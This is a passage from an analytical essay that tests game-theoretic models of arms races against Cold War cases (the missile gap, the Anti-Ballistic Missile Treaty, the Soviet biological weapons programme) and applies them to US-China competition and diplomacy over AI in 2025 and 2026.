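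One side's military spending usually doesn't track the other's closely. Thomas Cusack and Michael Ward (1981) found that domestic politics and economics explained American, Soviet and Chinese military budgets better than rivals' spending did. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, complained of the Soviet Union in 1979: "When we build, they build. When we cut, they build." India and Pakistan fit Richardson's model better than most pairs, according to Paul Dunne and Ron Smith's review *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (2007).

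The weak link between rivals' arms spending is evidence against conditional cooperation, but not against the prisoner's dilemma. A state with a dominant strategy would build at its own pace whatever its rival did, as Brown described. The data are also poor, since Western figures for Soviet spending were estimates. Annual budgets may also miss a response, because a government may react to what it expects its rival to build in ten years' time rather than to this year's spending.

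The table shows what each account would predict in three individual cases. The prisoner's dilemma here is a game that the states play once.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Conditional cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missile gap** | The United States builds missiles whatever it believes | It builds if it expects a Soviet build-up | It builds while it sees a Soviet build-up, and stops if it sees none |
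| **Missile defence treaty** | Both sides build defences | Both hold back if they trust each other | Both hold back until one catches the other cheating |
| **Biological weapons ban** | Both sides cheat | A side cheats only if it expects the other to | A side cheats only if it thinks the other already has |

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence estimated that the Soviets might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election. By September 1961, after reconnaissance satellites had begun to send back photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10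 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, and the United States was well ahead.

The false alarm helped speed up American missile programmes, as a stag hunt or conditional cooperation would predict. But the United States kept building after learning the truth, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that year that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal had it known more about Soviet plans. He said officials had still feared what the Soviet Union might build later. Desmond Ball, in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), gives more weight to bargaining in Washington, where the air force wanted far more missiles and the administration doubted that Congress would accept many fewer.

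The Soviet Union, which had earlier raced much less than Americans feared, overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles around 1970. A prisoner's dilemma would explain why both sides kept building, but so would a stag hunt in which each side expected the other to keep building. By the late 1960s, both had good reason to expect that.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

A state that could shoot down most of its rival's missiles might be tempted to strike first, and the rival would want to build more missiles so that enough got through. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was meant to prevent both. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defensive sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. Each side could check the other's compliance by satellite, and the treaty forbade interference with these checks.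 Neither side had built a nationwide defence by the time the United States withdrew in 2002.

A one-shot prisoner's dilemma does not predict this, but a repeated one can, since each side could see a breach and respond to it. In 1983 American satellites spotted a serious Soviet breach, a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not permit it. The United States protested for years but stayed in the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. A strict conditional cooperator would have retaliated sooner. The American response fits a stag hunt better, because a player in that game has no reason to race while it still expects the other to hold back on the whole.

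The two sides may also have given up little by signing the treaty. Defences were expensive, and an attacker could overwhelm them more cheaply by adding warheads. The United States shut its only site in 1976, months after completing it, although the treaty allowed it to keep the site. If a defence wasn't worth having even when the rival had agreed to limits, there was little temptation to break the treaty. Both sides also multiplied the warheads on their offensive missiles, which the treaty didn't limit. When President George W. Bush withdrew, he cited the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and "rogue states", not Russian cheating. Restraint ended because American views of the payoffs had changed, which none of the three accounts predicts unless someone revises the payoffs first.

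### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union. His advisers saw little military use for biological weapons in a country with nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, and employed tens of thousands of people at the programme's height. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the work only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme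 in 1992.

Soviet conduct under the Biological Weapons Convention fits a prisoner's dilemma, but American conduct does not. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of violations in the 1980s but did not restart its own offensive programme, so it was not a conditional cooperator either. It seems to have thought biological weapons were not worth having, whatever its rival did. The Soviet motive is less clear. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former sites in 1991. If Soviet leaders believed the same, they may have been playing a stag hunt while wrongly believing that the United States was defecting.

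The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, both signed in 1972, differed most in what each side could see. Satellites can photograph the large radars and launch sites that a missile defence needs, but a biological weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine factory. AI falls between the two. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot tell whether its chips are training a dangerous model or serving customers. A government that wanted to match its rival's restraint would therefore need inspections or some other source of information about what happens inside the data centre.

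### Chips, metals and retaliation

Most American and Chinese actions on AI have been export controls, and in 2025 these followed a pattern of retaliation. In April, two days after President Trump announced broad tariffs, China began to require export licences for several rare earths, metals with many uses in electronics. The United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China later that month, then relented in the summer. In September it extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of companies already on the list, and in October China widened its controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October, and both governments suspended their latest measures for a year.

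This looks like conditional cooperation, since each side escalated after the other did and they backed down together. But an export control slows the rival without making anyone's own AI development faster or less careful. Such controls show how hostile the two states are, which matters for enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but they are little evidence of how either state would treat safety.

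The truce left disputes over rare earths and AI unresolved. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, China promised to address American concerns about rare earth shortages, but fnnews (2026) found no specific agreement on them. Talks on AI guardrails at that time ended with nothing signed (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). A White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI (Axios, 2026, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*). In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

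In November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on advanced chips three days before Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. The new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own.

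### Agreements and their limits

When Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the two governments put their first commitments of the year on AI in writing. They set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two texts are almost identical. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) schedules the next exchange "in" November, while the White House text schedules it "by" November. The White House text also replaces "AI" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints both texts). Earlier that week, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a system for notifying each other of incidents that affect national security, according to Roytburg's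 *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

Trump rejected anything more ambitious almost immediately. On 26 September he told reporters that he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later, on the day AI companies signed the White House Accord, he said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

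His reasoning conflicts with some of the race models. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a large lead makes it easier for the stronger state to pause, but only if it takes the danger seriously. If a government sees no danger, racing is the only equilibrium. Trump has called the fears about AI a "hoax". On this reading, the United States is behaving as the model predicts given its president's beliefs, so a critic would have to argue about those beliefs rather than about Nash equilibrium.

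The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced further claims of agreement but less in writing. Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes the phrase as "minimum guardrails". Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent said on television that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

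The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but presents this as his own view. It doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue on AI** | In writing | In writing |
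| **Channel for AI incidents** | In writing | In writing |
| **Humans involved in military decisions** | Bessent's spoken account | Absent from the published account |
| **Guardrails** | Trump's spoken account | Absent from the published account |
| **Limit on the speed of development** | None | None |

A state could keep its written commitments, holding every meeting of the dialogue and reporting its accidents promptly, and still race at full speed. In Cooper and colleagues' stag hunt, messages helped because each player announced what they were about to do, but neither government has announced that it will slow down if the other does. The incident channel might still stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

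Smaller states have tried to go further without the United States and China. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". Neither the United States nor China signed. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, so signing it does not require anyone to slow down.

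The most telling evidence would be one government's reaction to a real slowdown by the other, but neither has slowed down yet. Lifland's proposal would test this. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence, and then as slowly as it could without losing. This is conditional cooperation with a generous first move. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so the United States could not achieve it alone. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and argues that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build advanced AI first.

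### Whether both are racing to the same place

Two states can compete over AI without wanting the same thing from it. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Some Chinese companies have similar ambitions. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as his company's goal, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke of going beyond AGI to superintelligence.

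The Chinese government's plans are mostly about using AI. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Roytburg reports that in July 2026 China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries and pitched it to the developing world as a way to share the technology. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that the Chinese state is pushing to build superintelligence, and that Americans who claim it is to justify their own haste may cause it to start.

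Both camps can accept these facts and disagree about what they mean. A government short of advanced chips might talk about applications because it can't compete at the frontier, and change course once it can. It might also change course if it came to believe that the United States was close to superintelligence. A published plan is better evidence of what China is doing now than of what it would do in either case.

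The likelihood of China building superintelligence matters a great deal in a stag hunt and hardly at all in a prisoner's dilemma, where the United States would race anyway. In Katzke and Futerman's stag hunt example, the United States would build superintelligence if there were a 20% chance of China doing so, but would hold back at 5%. If the true figure is low, the United States could be repeating the mistake of the missile gap.

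### Talking about a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh began much of this debate with *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They separate the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. Even if nobody is racing, they argue, talk of winning and losing can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make governments less willing to discuss safety with each other. It can also start a race by persuading each side that the other is already racing.

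Officials use this language freely. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed heavy regulation of AI "because we'll lose the race to China", according to KSL. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that Trump sees AI leadership as a geopolitical contest and wants minimal regulation for that reason. It is hard to tell from such statements whether the language shapes the policy or is only used to promote it.

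Laboratory experiments can separate the two, because the experimenter can change the name of a game and nothing else. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross did this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *The Name of the Game* (2004). About two thirds of players cooperated in the first round when it was called the "Community Game", compared with about one third when it was called the "Wall Street Game". Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found a similar effect in *Social Framing Effects* (2012), but it vanished when players moved in turn instead of simultaneously. This suggests that a game's name affects cooperation mainly by changing what players expect of each other.

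If so, race language should do the most harm where rivals cannot see what the other side is doing, as with secret AI research. How much harm is uncertain, because the players in these experiments had little to go on except the name of the game. They knew almost nothing about each other, whereas a government has intelligence agencies and decades of experience with its rival.
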